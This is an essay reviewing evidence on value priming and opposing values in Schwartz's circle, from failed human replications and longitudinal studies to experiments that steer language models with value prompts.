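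Another objection concerns the helping experiments themselves. *Junk Studies Pollute the Literature* (2024), a post on Replication Index, a blog that audits psychological research, points out that all nine studies in the original money paper succeeded. Even a good study of a real effect sometimes misses it. If each study had an 80% chance of success, all nine would succeed about 13% of the time. At 50%, which is more typical of small experiments, that would happen about once in 500 papers. The most likely explanation is that some failures went unreported. The post also criticizes the money-priming literature for remaining uncorrected after a decade of failed replications.

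The same arithmetic also counts against the 2009 paper, but less strongly. Maio and colleagues found a significant difference between the two opposing primes on five behavioural outcomes. If the true difference was half a standard deviation each time, the chance of a significant result with groups of that size was about 55% for each outcome in Experiments 2 and 5, and about 33% in Experiments 3 and 4. All five would be significant only about 2% of the time, or about 37% of the time if the true difference was 0.8 standard deviations. So either priming opposite values produces large differences in behaviour, or some less successful results are missing. In the paper's favour, it reports one clear failure, the ratings of positive traits in Experiment 2.

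### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected every close replication of a social priming study they could find. Their main search was in spring 2020. They included 70 replications of 49 original findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies.

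The average effect was 0.72 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications. The replication found a smaller effect than the original in 66 of the 70 cases (94%), and a significant effect in the same direction in only 12 (17%). When Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the original studies' p values, seven or eight of the 49 findings were not significant, with values between .052 and .079. In Experiments 3 and 4, the comparisons with the control group that came closest to showing suppression had p values of .08, at the edge of this range.

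What best predicted success was who ran the replication.

| | At least one original author on the team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average effect size | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The right-hand column is strong evidence against the effects. The p values of the independent replications were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if none of the effects existed, and sampling error alone could account for almost all the variation in their results. The independent teams also had more than enough participants to detect effects as large as those in the original studies. Half of all the replications had at least 126.

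Original authors may succeed more often because they know how to run their own experiments. They may also be keener to see them work, more flexible in analysing the data, or less inclined to publish a failure. The preregistration results offer a hint about which explanations are right. One of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others, and all 11 of those came from teams that included an original author. The preregistered replications also tended to be independent, so these results don't cleanly separate the explanations.

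One laboratory ran all five of the 2009 experiments, including Experiment 4, which was partly meant to back up Experiment 3. None was preregistered, which was normal then. In these respects they resemble the studies in the left-hand column, where positive results are common but other laboratories have not reproduced them.

Mac Giolla and colleagues searched only one database of published papers, plus conference programmes, and others could dispute what they counted as social priming. The 49 findings were also not a random sample, because researchers tend to repeat results they already find suspicious. The failure rate may therefore be higher than it would be in the rest of the field. Still, independent teams tested 35 different findings, and none replicated. If only one priming finding in ten were real, and each finding had a single replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,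 a random set of 35 findings would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Unless the replicators were very good at picking out false findings, the share of real effects can't be much higher than one in ten.

### How a meta-analysis finds an effect of 0.37

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, came to the opposite conclusion, that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon" (quoted by Mac Giolla and colleagues). They combined the results of 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about the same across different procedures and whether or not the primes named a behaviour. It also changed little after several statistical adjustments for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies more often than failed ones.

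The two teams could reach these results because they averaged different sets of studies. Dai's team averaged the literature, which is mostly original studies, while Mac Giolla's team averaged attempts to repeat such studies. If the literature contains mostly studies that found an effect, its average will be too high even if every study is reported correctly.

The size of the overestimate depends on the size of the studies. The typical original study in Mac Giolla's review had 57 participants, about 28 in each of two groups. With so few people, a difference has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be significant. If a thousand such experiments tested a prime that does nothing, about 25 would produce a significant effect in the expected direction by luck, and those 25 would have an average effect of around 0.6. A literature in which six studies in ten were such flukes, and the other four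 averaged zero, would have an overall average close to 0.37.

Getting that many significant results by luck alone would take an implausible number of unpublished failures, roughly 40 experiments for every published fluke. But a researcher who measures several outcomes, tries the analysis with and without certain participants, and reports the version that worked can get a significant result from one or two experiments. Mac Giolla and colleagues cite an exchange between Dijksterhuis, co-author of the professor study, and the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack as suggesting that such practices, including leaving out results that did not fit, explain many of the failed replications.

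This is also why the bias adjustments don't settle the matter. The ones Dai and colleagues used mostly estimate what the average effect would be if significant results were several times more likely to be published than others. This corrects fairly well for unpublished null results, but less well for flexible analysis, which changes the studies' results as well as their chances of publication. Mac Giolla and colleagues note more generally that no correction is perfect, and that how well each one works depends on how common such practices are, which nobody knows.

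The replications deserve more weight than the 351 studies, because the replicators had less room to choose which results to report and, in 27 of the 70 cases, had committed to a plan in advance. The average across 52 independent replications is almost certainly below 0.03, so the average of 0.37 is unlikely to describe a typical priming experiment. The 351 studies may still mix some real effects with many false ones, and the replicators may have happened to test the false ones. This could be part of the explanation, since *Priming Behavior* covers a much wider range of studies than the replications do.

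Even if 0.37 is right, it offers limited support to the 2009 paper, because it measures how far primes promote the behaviour associated with them, not whether they reduce behaviour tied to an opposing value. An effect of 0.37 also implies that the 2009 experiments were too small. Experiments 3 and 4 would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference between a prime and the control group, and Experiment 5 about a one-in-three chance. An 80% chance would require about 115 people per group. If suppression were half as strong as the direct effect, the same chance of detecting it would require about 460 per group.

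### What defenders say about context and motivation

In *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, Albarracin and Dai (2021) object that critics have used failed repeats of a few underpowered studies from the 2000s to dismiss priming as a whole. Both also worked on the 2023 meta-analysis. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't defend the 2009 experiments, which are also small studies from the 2000s.

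The most common defence of priming is that its effects depend on context. Joseph Cesario, and separately Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack, argued in 2014 that a prime may work in one setting and not in another for reasons nobody yet understands, so a failed replication may only show that the prime doesn't work in that setting. This argument has some merit. *Subliminal Influence on Generosity* notes that cues such as pictures of watching eyes have strong effects on generosity in some studies but not in others. A word like "tradition" may also mean different things to students in Cardiff and New Jersey.

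Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that, for this defence to hold, all 52 independent replications would have had to take place in settings that cancelled the effect. More than 160 researchers took part, so it is also unlikely that they all lacked the skill of the original teams. Mac Giolla and colleagues ask defenders to state in advance where an effect should appear, because otherwise no failed replication could count against it. If achievement words reduce helping only under unknown conditions that happened to hold in one Cardiff laboratory, the 2009 results can't be used to predict what will happen anywhere else.

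The argument from motivation is more specific and easier to test. Schwartz expected a primed value to affect behaviour mainly in people who already rank that value highly. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern for primes that named the behaviour, which had weaker effects when the behaviour mattered less to people, but not for other primes. An achievement prime might therefore affect ambitious students but not others, and the average across all students would hide the effect.

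But if the prime moved responsive people by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing to anyone else, an overall average of 0.03 would mean that only about one person in twenty was responsive. None of the 2009 priming experiments measured participants' own values beforehand, so they can't show whether the effects came from the people who should have been most responsive.

Outside psychology, people who wanted to use value priming often didn't ask whether it works. RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), a blog post from a British charity, observed that environmental campaigners argued about how priming works but seldom about whether it does. Its author thought that priming probably does work "in the broadest sense", then wondered whether that belief came from taking too many studies at face value. The Common Cause Foundation, which encourages campaigners to appeal to certain values, published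 a table of priming studies in its toolkit. The foundation acknowledges that such studies mostly measure short-term effects, but argues that engaging a value repeatedly can make it permanently more important to a person. Brief priming experiments can't support that claim about lasting change, even when they succeed.

### How far to trust each of the 2009 experiments

The table shows how well the evidence now supports each experiment's results. Experiment 5 has two rows because the evidence differs for its two behaviours.

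| Experiment | Most relevant later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-confrontation and value rankings | No close replication, and failures of priming don't apply | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| 2. Stimulation, tradition and modesty | Failed repeats of the same sentence task with hostility and with other values | Weak |
| 3. Security, self-direction and cleanliness | The same | Weak |
| 4. Security, self-direction and curiosity | No repeat of the memory task, but a poor record for priming in general | Weak, though less directly challenged |
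| 5. Achievement, benevolence and words found | Two failed repeats of the achievement effect it builds on | Doubtful |
| 5. Achievement, benevolence and time volunteered | No repeat; the related work on money is in doubt | Unconfirmed, and the size is not credible |

Experiment 1 holds up best because it told participants openly what their peers supposedly valued, and no priming result suggests that people ignore such information. Its problems, such as the forced ranking and the pressure to fit in, were already there in 2009.

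Experiments 2 and 3 now have little support. Their evidence for suppression was weak from the start, and the sentence task has since failed to produce a meaningful effect on judgements of hostility or, in Pathak and Jia's study, on the primed values themselves. The sentences about clean hands may still have made people cleaner, but explaining that effect would not require the value circle.

The memory task in Experiments 4 and 5 is harder to judge because it was much less subtle than most of the primes in the failed replications. This makes some effect on behaviour more likely, but it also makes participants more likely to have taken the words as a hint. If they did, even a successful replication would not show that one value had weakened another.

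The drop in volunteering after the achievement prime is still the strongest single piece of evidence for suppression, but the study probably overestimated its size. The estimate was 0.90 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.4. Even the low end of that interval is slightly above the average effect that Dai and colleagues report for primes on the behaviour they are meant to encourage, and suppression should be weaker than that direct effect. A large independent repeat would most likely find a small drop or none.

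## Value change measured without priming, 2009 to 2026

If achievement and benevolence conflict within a person, the conflict should show up without priming. Students who come to care more about success over a year should tend to care less about helping others. Bardi and colleagues looked for this pattern in four samples and published the results in 2009, the same year as the Cardiff experiments. They had reason to doubt they would find it, because an experimenter primes one value at a time, while a year of ordinary life can affect many, sometimes including two opposite ones.

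### Values that change on their own

Participants filled in the same value questionnaire twice. The table gives the average change in the self-enhancement and self-transcendence values, and asterisks mark significant changes. The figures for the first three samples are based on centred ratings. The Australians picked the most and least important values from sets of six, so their figures are on a different scale.

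| Sample | Time gap | Power | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school pupils, mostly in Germany | 9 months | +0.19* | +0.10* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| 129 British students | 1 year | +0.23* | −0.10 | −0.11* | +0.04 |
| 119 British students | 3 months | +0.19* | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.10* |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.24 | −0.15 (social), −0.03 (nature) |

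Power rose and benevolence fell in every sample, as the value circle predicts, though not always significantly. The changes were small, at about 0.23 standard deviations for power and 0.15 for benevolence among the pupils. Other opposing values sometimes moved in the same direction. Achievement and benevolence both fell slightly among the students followed for a year, and power and universalism both rose among those followed for three months. Averages can't show whether opposing values change in opposite directions within a person, because the people whose power values rose may not be the ones whose benevolence fell.

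Bardi and colleagues calculated how much each person's score on each value changed and correlated the changes for every pair of values. They plotted the values on a map, placing two values close together if they tended to rise and fall together. In all four samples, the values lay roughly in the order of the circle, with two exceptions each time. In the one-year sample, for instance, achievement was near the middle of the map, so its changes had no clear link to those of any value group.

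In another exception, benevolence and universalism swapped places in three of the four samples, because a rise in achievement or another self-interested value tended to go with a larger fall in universalism than in benevolence. This matters for the career-coaching example because, if it holds generally, a person who becomes more ambitious may lose more concern for strangers and nature than for friends.

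The strength of the pattern is less clear. Bardi and colleagues describe the rises in compatible values as slight and don't report how far one value falls when its opposite rises by a given amount. The two dimensions of the map accounted for 33% to 36% of the variation in people's changes. Two dimensions would account for at least 20% even if the ten scores were unrelated, so most of the change in people's values had little to do with the circle or was measurement error.

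Centring also exaggerates the conflict between values. With ten equally variable changes, it fixes their average correlation at about −.11, whether or not any values conflict. The Australian scores have a similar problem, since choosing one value as most important means passing over the others. Bardi and colleagues correctly reply that centring can't explain why the falls occur specifically in opposing values. They also report promising results from fitting a circular model to uncentred scores. But values can form a circle even if all their correlations are positive, as long as opposite values have the weakest correlations. The studies therefore give much stronger evidence for the order of values around the circle than for an actual fall in the opposing value when one rises.

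Only the Australian study looked at why values changed. Participants reported which of 33 life events had happened to them, and each event carried a score, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals changed their values more (r = .25), though the totals explain only about 6% of the variation. Age mattered less than life events. The totals did not predict which values would rise or fall.

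These patterns may develop slowly, because people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting values and eventually give one up. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, tested this idea with 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples. If conflict drives change, children whose priorities fit Schwartz's theoretical circle of values badly should change most, and they did. The link was stronger when the researchers compared each child with the typical pattern in that child's sample instead of with the circle. Careless answering could produce the same result, because a child who ticks boxes at random will fit the circle badly the first time and seem to have changed a lot by the second.

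### Values from one activity to the next

Testing the fast explanation, in which thinking about achievement pushes concern for others aside, requires evidence on a scale of minutes. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish a value trait, which is what matters to a person in general, from a value state, which is what matters to them during a particular activity. Schwartz's theory allows a person to hold both achievement and benevolence as traits and act on them at different times, but not to serve both in a single act. To measure value states, the researchers asked people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it.

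The first study of this kind, *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, covers 13,873 acts by 374 people. Their value states formed the circle only when they had chosen what they were doing. The ranking of their values during activities also differed substantially from their general priorities, which suggests that the situation strongly influences which values matter at a given moment.

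This is some support for a circle in the short term, but it doesn't show that one value suppresses another. Someone writing a job application will probably rate achievement as important and benevolence as unimportant because the task has nothing to do with helping anyone. Automatic suppression also doesn't easily explain why the circle was missing when activities were imposed, since it should work whether or not people chose the activity. More likely, people choose activities that serve several compatible values at once.

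Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, examined four structures: differences between people and variation within each person, for both traits and states. They used three partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, who reported on their activities for a week. All four structures matched the circle to some degree and were stable over time. The circle therefore also describes variation within a person, but these data don't show what would happen if someone else activated a value.

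### Two routes to a changed value

Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that a value can change by an automatic or an effortful route. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings activates a value that a person associates with it. Their example is a newcomer from a collectivist culture whose flatmate invites her, in the local language, to a spa. The language brings hedonism to mind before she has thought about the cost. Because she doesn't notice this, she has little reason to resist it. On the effortful route, something makes a person think about a value and question how important it should be. This can produce a reasoned change, but the person may also reject the message, especially if the value is central to who they are.

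The first change is usually temporary by either route. Bardi and Goodwin think it lasts only if similar cues or challenges keep coming, or if a single episode makes the person think enough to become convinced. They list five things that can start the process: priming, adapting to new circumstances, identifying with a group, wanting to be consistent, and direct persuasion. They expect direct persuasion to change values little because people resist it.

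The evidence offered for the automatic route came largely from priming experiments. In one, bilingual people in Hong Kong gave more priority to individualistic values when they answered a questionnaire in English than in Chinese. Later failures to repeat priming studies make the automatic route much less secure than it looked at the time, though they don't refute the Hong Kong result. The effortful route doesn't depend on priming, and neither does the idea that a new job or country changes people through repeated experience.

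Bardi and Goodwin also define value change as any change, however brief, in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire. This makes change easy to detect, but it also means a study can report value change when people's answers differed for only ten minutes.

### Experiments that set out to change values

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles. Most used ratings, and 14 tried to raise self-transcendence values alone. The reported effects were mostly small to medium. All the tasks produced some significant effect, which is as suspicious as it was in the money-priming studies. Even if each experiment had an 80% chance of success, all 25 would succeed only about once in 265 attempts. Russo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed articles and acknowledge that unsuccessful experiments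 may have gone unpublished.

The best-known exercise comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014). For half an hour, students read about the benefits of helping others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one such occasion, and wrote an essay persuading others that helping matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality. Across three experiments with 142 students, the exercise raised benevolence and made students more willing to volunteer. Russo and colleagues put the rise in values at 0.53 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.43 four weeks later. The groups were small, with 18 students each in the first experiment. The exercise also combined priming with open persuasion, so its success can't show that the automatic route works.

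The questionnaires also covered achievement and power, which might have fallen when benevolence rose. But Russo and colleagues name only three papers in which an intervention also affected opposing values, and this is not one of them. The first is the 2009 paper, whose self-confrontation experiment used rankings. In the second, Bain and colleagues told people that a value such as ambition was either part of human nature or a product of society. People who read the "human nature" version rated the value above its opposites, but that gap could appear even if ratings of the opposites did not change.

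The third paper offers the best evidence. Döring and Hillbrink showed scenes from the film *Into the Wild* to adolescents aged 13 to 15, while a control group did a puzzle. Stimulation, self-direction and universalism rose among the viewers, and conservation fell. Russo and colleagues put the effect at 0.53 standard deviations for conservation and 0.40 for universalism. This is the pattern expected if strengthening some values suppresses the opposing ones, and it appeared in ratings. However, the film follows a young man who gives away his savings and leaves his family to live in the wild. Its message is as much against security and conformity as it is for freedom, so it may have lowered conservation directly rather than as a side effect.

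In one experiment in the review, Hirose asked people how much pleasure they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Their ratings of values in general then rose, which a ranking would not have shown. Three months later, only their ratings of protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher.

### How campaigners used the 2009 result

Charities began acting on the priming results while researchers were still working out how values change. The Common Cause movement encouraged them to appeal to "intrinsic" values, such as community and acceptance, which roughly match self-transcendence, and to avoid "extrinsic" ones, such as wealth and status, which roughly match self-enhancement. On this view, a campaign that promotes saving energy as a way to save money might persuade some people but weaken their concern for the environment.

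In *Summary of published research*, Sanderson and McQuilkin compiled the table of priming studies in the movement's toolkit. They list the achievement and benevolence experiment twice, once for each behaviour, and report that students volunteered for about 60 minutes after the benevolence prime, 40 minutes in the control group and 30 minutes after the achievement prime. They do not mention that nobody had repeated the experiment, and they give effect sizes only in a longer version available on request.

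In another study, which seems even closer to what campaigners needed, people answered a quiz about car sharing that stressed either the environment or saving money. The researchers then checked whether they recycled a piece of paper. The recycling rate was 83% after the environmental quiz, 39% in the control group and 15% after the money quiz. But the study had only 50 people in four groups, so the evidence that talking about money suppressed recycling is a difference of three people, between five of 13 in the control group and two of 13 after the money quiz.

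The table also includes a 2014 study in which Maio and colleagues asked 60 students how persuasive they found arguments that supported one value by appealing to another. For example, one argument said that creativity is good because it makes people curious, which is a neighbouring value. Others said that it gives people influence, which is orthogonal, or that it strengthens social order, which is opposed. The students found the neighbouring reasons most persuasive, but they found the opposing reasons no less persuasive than the orthogonal ones. The 2009 priming experiments did not compare opposing with orthogonal values, and this comparison gives no sign that opposition has any effect beyond a lack of similarity. Campaigners could have taken the result as a warning, although the study measured how persuasive the arguments were, not whether anyone's values changed.

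One result went in the opposite direction. People who had completed words related to power kept less money for themselves and left more for the next group. Sanderson and McQuilkin call this result "conspicuously anomalous", but a table of small priming studies gives little basis for deciding which result is the anomaly.

Common Cause also ran its own study, which the RSA post describes. The participants all cared more about extrinsic values than intrinsic ones. Those who wrote about acceptance and broad-mindedness then spoke about social and environmental problems with a stronger sense of duty than those who wrote about wealth and popularity. When the post questioned priming, Maio and the psychologist Tim Kasser, who had both worked on the study, replied in the comments. They said it made little sense to doubt priming in general, acknowledged that their study had weaknesses, and asked whether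 anyone could offer another explanation. Perhaps people who have just written thoughtfully about accepting others keep the same tone when they answer the next question. That effect would not need an unconscious process, because the participants knew what they had been writing about.

Besides relying on priming, the advice assumed that small laboratory effects would survive in a world full of other messages, and that repeating them would change people permanently. Bardi and Goodwin's theory supports the second assumption, but the evidence for it comes from people who moved country or changed jobs, and a charity leaflet is a much weaker influence than either.

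### What is left without priming

Apart from the priming experiments, the evidence supports the slow mechanism better than the fast one. Bardi and colleagues tested how well the changes in values fitted the circle by forcing the values into its four regions and measuring how much the misfit score rose, where zero is a perfect fit. Among the pupils, the score barely rose, from 0.068 to 0.074. Among the students followed for only three months, it rose from 0.15 to 0.23, the largest increase in the four samples. We would expect this if people need time to notice that two values conflict, though a single small sample could also fit badly by chance.

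Open persuasion probably works too, at least on the value it promotes. A value prompt for a language model is more like Arieli's exercises than a scrambled-sentence task. Judging by the human studies alone, such a prompt should raise its target value, but there is little reason to expect the opposing value to fall within a single conversation.

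## Prompts that make a model answer like a person with one dominant value, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began testing value prompts on language models in 2023, and at first they disagreed about whether such prompts changed even the target value. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, describe the early results as mixed. One of the 2023 teams, led by Grgur Kovač, found that inserting random paragraphs before a questionnaire changed the values a model reported. A shift after a value prompt might therefore have little to do with the value in the prompt.

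### Does a value's name change the answer?

Moore's team added one sentence, such as "Answer according to the value of self-direction", to each item in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. An item might describe a woman who likes thinking up new ideas, and the model had to choose between "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me". The name "self-direction" should change answers about creativity more than "universalism" or any other value name does. For each item, the researchers ranked the value it measures against eleven others by how much each name changed the answer. The other values had more influence, and none of the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, did much better than chance.

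The ranking measures how far a value's name moves the answer but ignores the direction, which is a flaw for anyone interested in opposing values. Suppose a model gives "like me" a probability of 95% for the creative woman before the prompt names a value. The name "self-direction" can then add at most five points. The name "conformity" might reverse the answer, as the value circle predicts, and move it by 70 points, yet the test would count this as a failure to steer. This flaw can't explain the whole result, because models tend to reject items about power, so the name "power" could still change those answers a lot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode values in a way their test did not measure.

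### Value anchors

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used a prompt they call a value anchor: "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "being ambitious and successful" or "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different values questionnaire, so they described the target value without copying the items that measured it. The model then answered, on a six-point scale, all 57 items of a newer Portrait Values Questionnaire, which divides Schwartz's ten values into 19.

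The researchers compared value anchors with four other prompts on six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They collected 300 sets of answers per prompt at each of two levels of randomness. For each prompt, they mapped the correlations between values and compared the map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table gives the range of mismatch across models and settings, where zero is a perfect match.

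| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| An age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short biography written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |

Value anchors gave the best or tied-for-best match in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting. With nothing added to the prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or gave conflicting answers to items about the same value.

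To see where the circle came from, Rozen and colleagues aligned the results so that the anchored value was always at zero, then averaged the scores at each distance from it. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle scored lowest. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the curve fitted a sine wave well, as the cosine formula predicts. If the anchors were evenly used, a value's general popularity can't have produced this curve, because every value counts equally at every distance. For example, models ranked power last or nearly last on average even with value anchors, but power's scores count equally as target, neighbour and opposite.

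Several differences could explain why the two teams disagreed. Rozen's prompts described a value instead of naming it, and attributed it to a person. Her team also presented the whole questionnaire at once, which might help a model keep its answers consistent. But when they gave the two Llama models the items one after another, the mismatch for value anchors stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. The teams also judged success differently. Moore's team wanted each value to have the most influence on its own items, while Rozen's wanted the whole set of answers to look like one person's. A model that strongly lowers its scores for the value opposite the target can fail Moore's test and pass Rozen's.

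### Seven models and five million questions

Yehudai and colleagues, again including Rozen, used more models and ten longer prompts, each of which names and defines a value. The benevolence prompt describes someone who cares about the welfare of people they see often and lists "helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal, and responsible". The universalism prompt mentions equality and environmental protection. The prompts are so detailed that a model that scores high on the target value is doing little more than paraphrasing its prompt.

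The team tested Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, two Llama 3 models, two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-235B. They asked over five million questions, but most were repeats because they ran every prompt 100 times.

In one test, the models answered yes or no to statements about politics, ethics, religion and personality, such as whether they liked following sports teams. The researchers calculated how often each value prompt led to agreement with each type of statement, then averaged the results within the four value groups. The averages for self-enhancement and self-transcendence correlated negatively, so the types of statement a model agreed with most under one group of prompts tended to be those it agreed with least under the other. The same was true of openness to change and conservation. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement also led to more agreement with conservative politics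 than prompts for the other two groups did, as in research on people.

For the main comparison, the models filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the researchers pooled the answers into a simulated population. The simplest version weighted the ten prompts equally. Other versions used an estimate that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. In the most successful of these, answers given without a value prompt made up 53% of the simulated population, and answers from the ten prompts made up the rest, weighted by how common each dominant value is among people.

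The researchers then mapped the correlations between values, as Rozen's team had done, and scored the map's similarity to the human one from 0 to 100. A random ordering of the ten values around a circle would score about 17 on average. The table also gives each model's average score on the behaviour questionnaires described below.

| Model | Value map, equal weights | Value map, with unprompted runs | Links to behaviour |
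|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 78.2 | 79.5 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.6 | 87.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.5 | 82.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.4 | 88.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 80.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.8 | 84.8 | 68.0 |

All seven models arranged the values in a recognisable circle. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but size predicted scores poorly across families. Adding the unprompted runs raised all seven scores, by 3.4 points on average.

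### Links to behaviour questionnaires

A person who values benevolence should also report helping people. Yehudai and colleagues tested such links with five questionnaires. For each questionnaire, they correlated every value with every behaviour in the simulated population, then measured how closely these correlations matched those in humans. A score of 100 would mean that the two sets of correlations were themselves perfectly correlated.

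| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Keeping 15 shekels, or giving them up so that a partner and a charity receive 15 each | 77.7 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | How often the person does each of 85 things | 72.5 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | Personality, in 60 items | 64.4 |
| Donation Causes | Likelihood of giving to each of nine kinds of cause | 45.2 |
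| Prosocialness Scale | Helping, sharing and caring, in 16 items | 39.1 |

The links are clearly better than chance overall, but uneven. The highest average is one of the least reliable, because the human correlations for the charity game come from only 46 business students, which gives each correlation a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way. The correlations for everyday behaviours are much more reliable because they come from 1,857 people in four countries. Llama 3 8B scored −4.1 on the Prosocialness Scale, so its links between values and helping bore no resemblance to those in people. The researchers mark nearly all the other scores as significant, but their test compares the average of 100 resamples with zero, and almost any score would pass with enough resamples.

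Models with good value maps did not always show realistic links between values and behaviour. Mixtral had the second-best map but the second-worst behaviour score, while the two GPT-OSS models had poor maps compared with the other models but good behaviour scores. All five questionnaires also record a model's answers about what it would do, which is a weaker test than observing what it does.

### Names, descriptions and examples

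Yehudai and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test with prompts that gave only the value's name. The names still changed the answers, but only part of the expected pattern of correlations appeared. This supports the idea that Moore's use of names without definitions was one reason for the negative result. A definition may help just by specifying the intended meaning. "Power" and "security" have many everyday meanings, and if a model interprets "security" as computer security, there is no reason to expect its answers to become more traditional.

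Another variant replaced the description with a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in, and the model being tested had to infer what kind of person would give those answers. Four of the seven models came within four points of their behaviour scores with the ordinary prompts, and one of these, GPT-OSS-120B, scored slightly higher. The other three, Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B, fell below 20. Some models can therefore infer a dominant value from a list of ratings, while others need it described in words.

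### How reliably the target value moves

None of these results shows how strong a value prompt has to be. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, extended Rozen's value anchors to four strengths, describing a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. Ten models answered 500 open questions, such as whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. A judge model ranked each answer among texts of known strength to produce a score from −10 to 10. The researchers then subtracted the score of the same model's answer without a value prompt, so they did measure change from a baseline, at least for the targeted value.

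The prompts changed some models' answers much more than others'. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed least, especially when the prompt asked them to reject a value. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most, and the other four fell in between. A small change can have different causes. When asked to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, Claude declined the role, while Phi-4 answered but proposed splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Gemini kept the money and told its friends to fend for themselves.

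The effect of prompting also varied by value. Hedonism scores were easy to raise but hard to lower. Security scores were already high without a prompt, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction, which seems partly due to how the prompts were worded. On one set of questions, prompts to reject conformity left its average score at 4.7, but prompts to reject its two components, obeying rules and not upsetting people, lowered it to −1.7.

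Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, found the same weakness with a very different method. They had a 13-billion-parameter model, a version of Wizard-Vicuna without safety training, continue 1,000 short dialogues. In the baseline prompt, they asked for a short response. In the value prompt, they asked for one that "aligns with the value" and named the value. A classifier then checked whether the text expressed that value. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives slightly more weight to keeping a value that the dialogue already expressed, rose from 0.57 with the baseline prompt to 0.83 with the value prompt. The classifier found the target value in about 55% of the dialogues after the baseline prompt and 82% after the value prompt.

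Self-direction gained most, from 37% to 84%, and conformity least, from 41% to 51%. Naming a value without defining it can therefore have a large effect on that value, so missing definitions can't be the only reason for Moore's result. But the classifier was unreliable. On texts with known labels, its average F1 score was 0.66 (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect). For self-direction, it chose correctly between support, opposition and neutrality only 52% of the time. Abbo and Belpaeme left the effect on the other nine values to future work.

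Judging values in free text is hard even for much larger models. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts directly, the models disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. The researchers instead had the models rank texts against each other because this cut disagreement to 29%, but that is still high for judging the direction of a value, let alone its strength.

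Finer control over strength is also doubtful. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model turned intensity words into numbers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 0.50, while "moderately" produced 0.45, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both produced 0.70. The experiment did not involve values, but graded value prompts rely on the same kind of word. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), scores for power, achievement and three other values also did not consistently rise or fall as the scenario in the prompt became more extreme.

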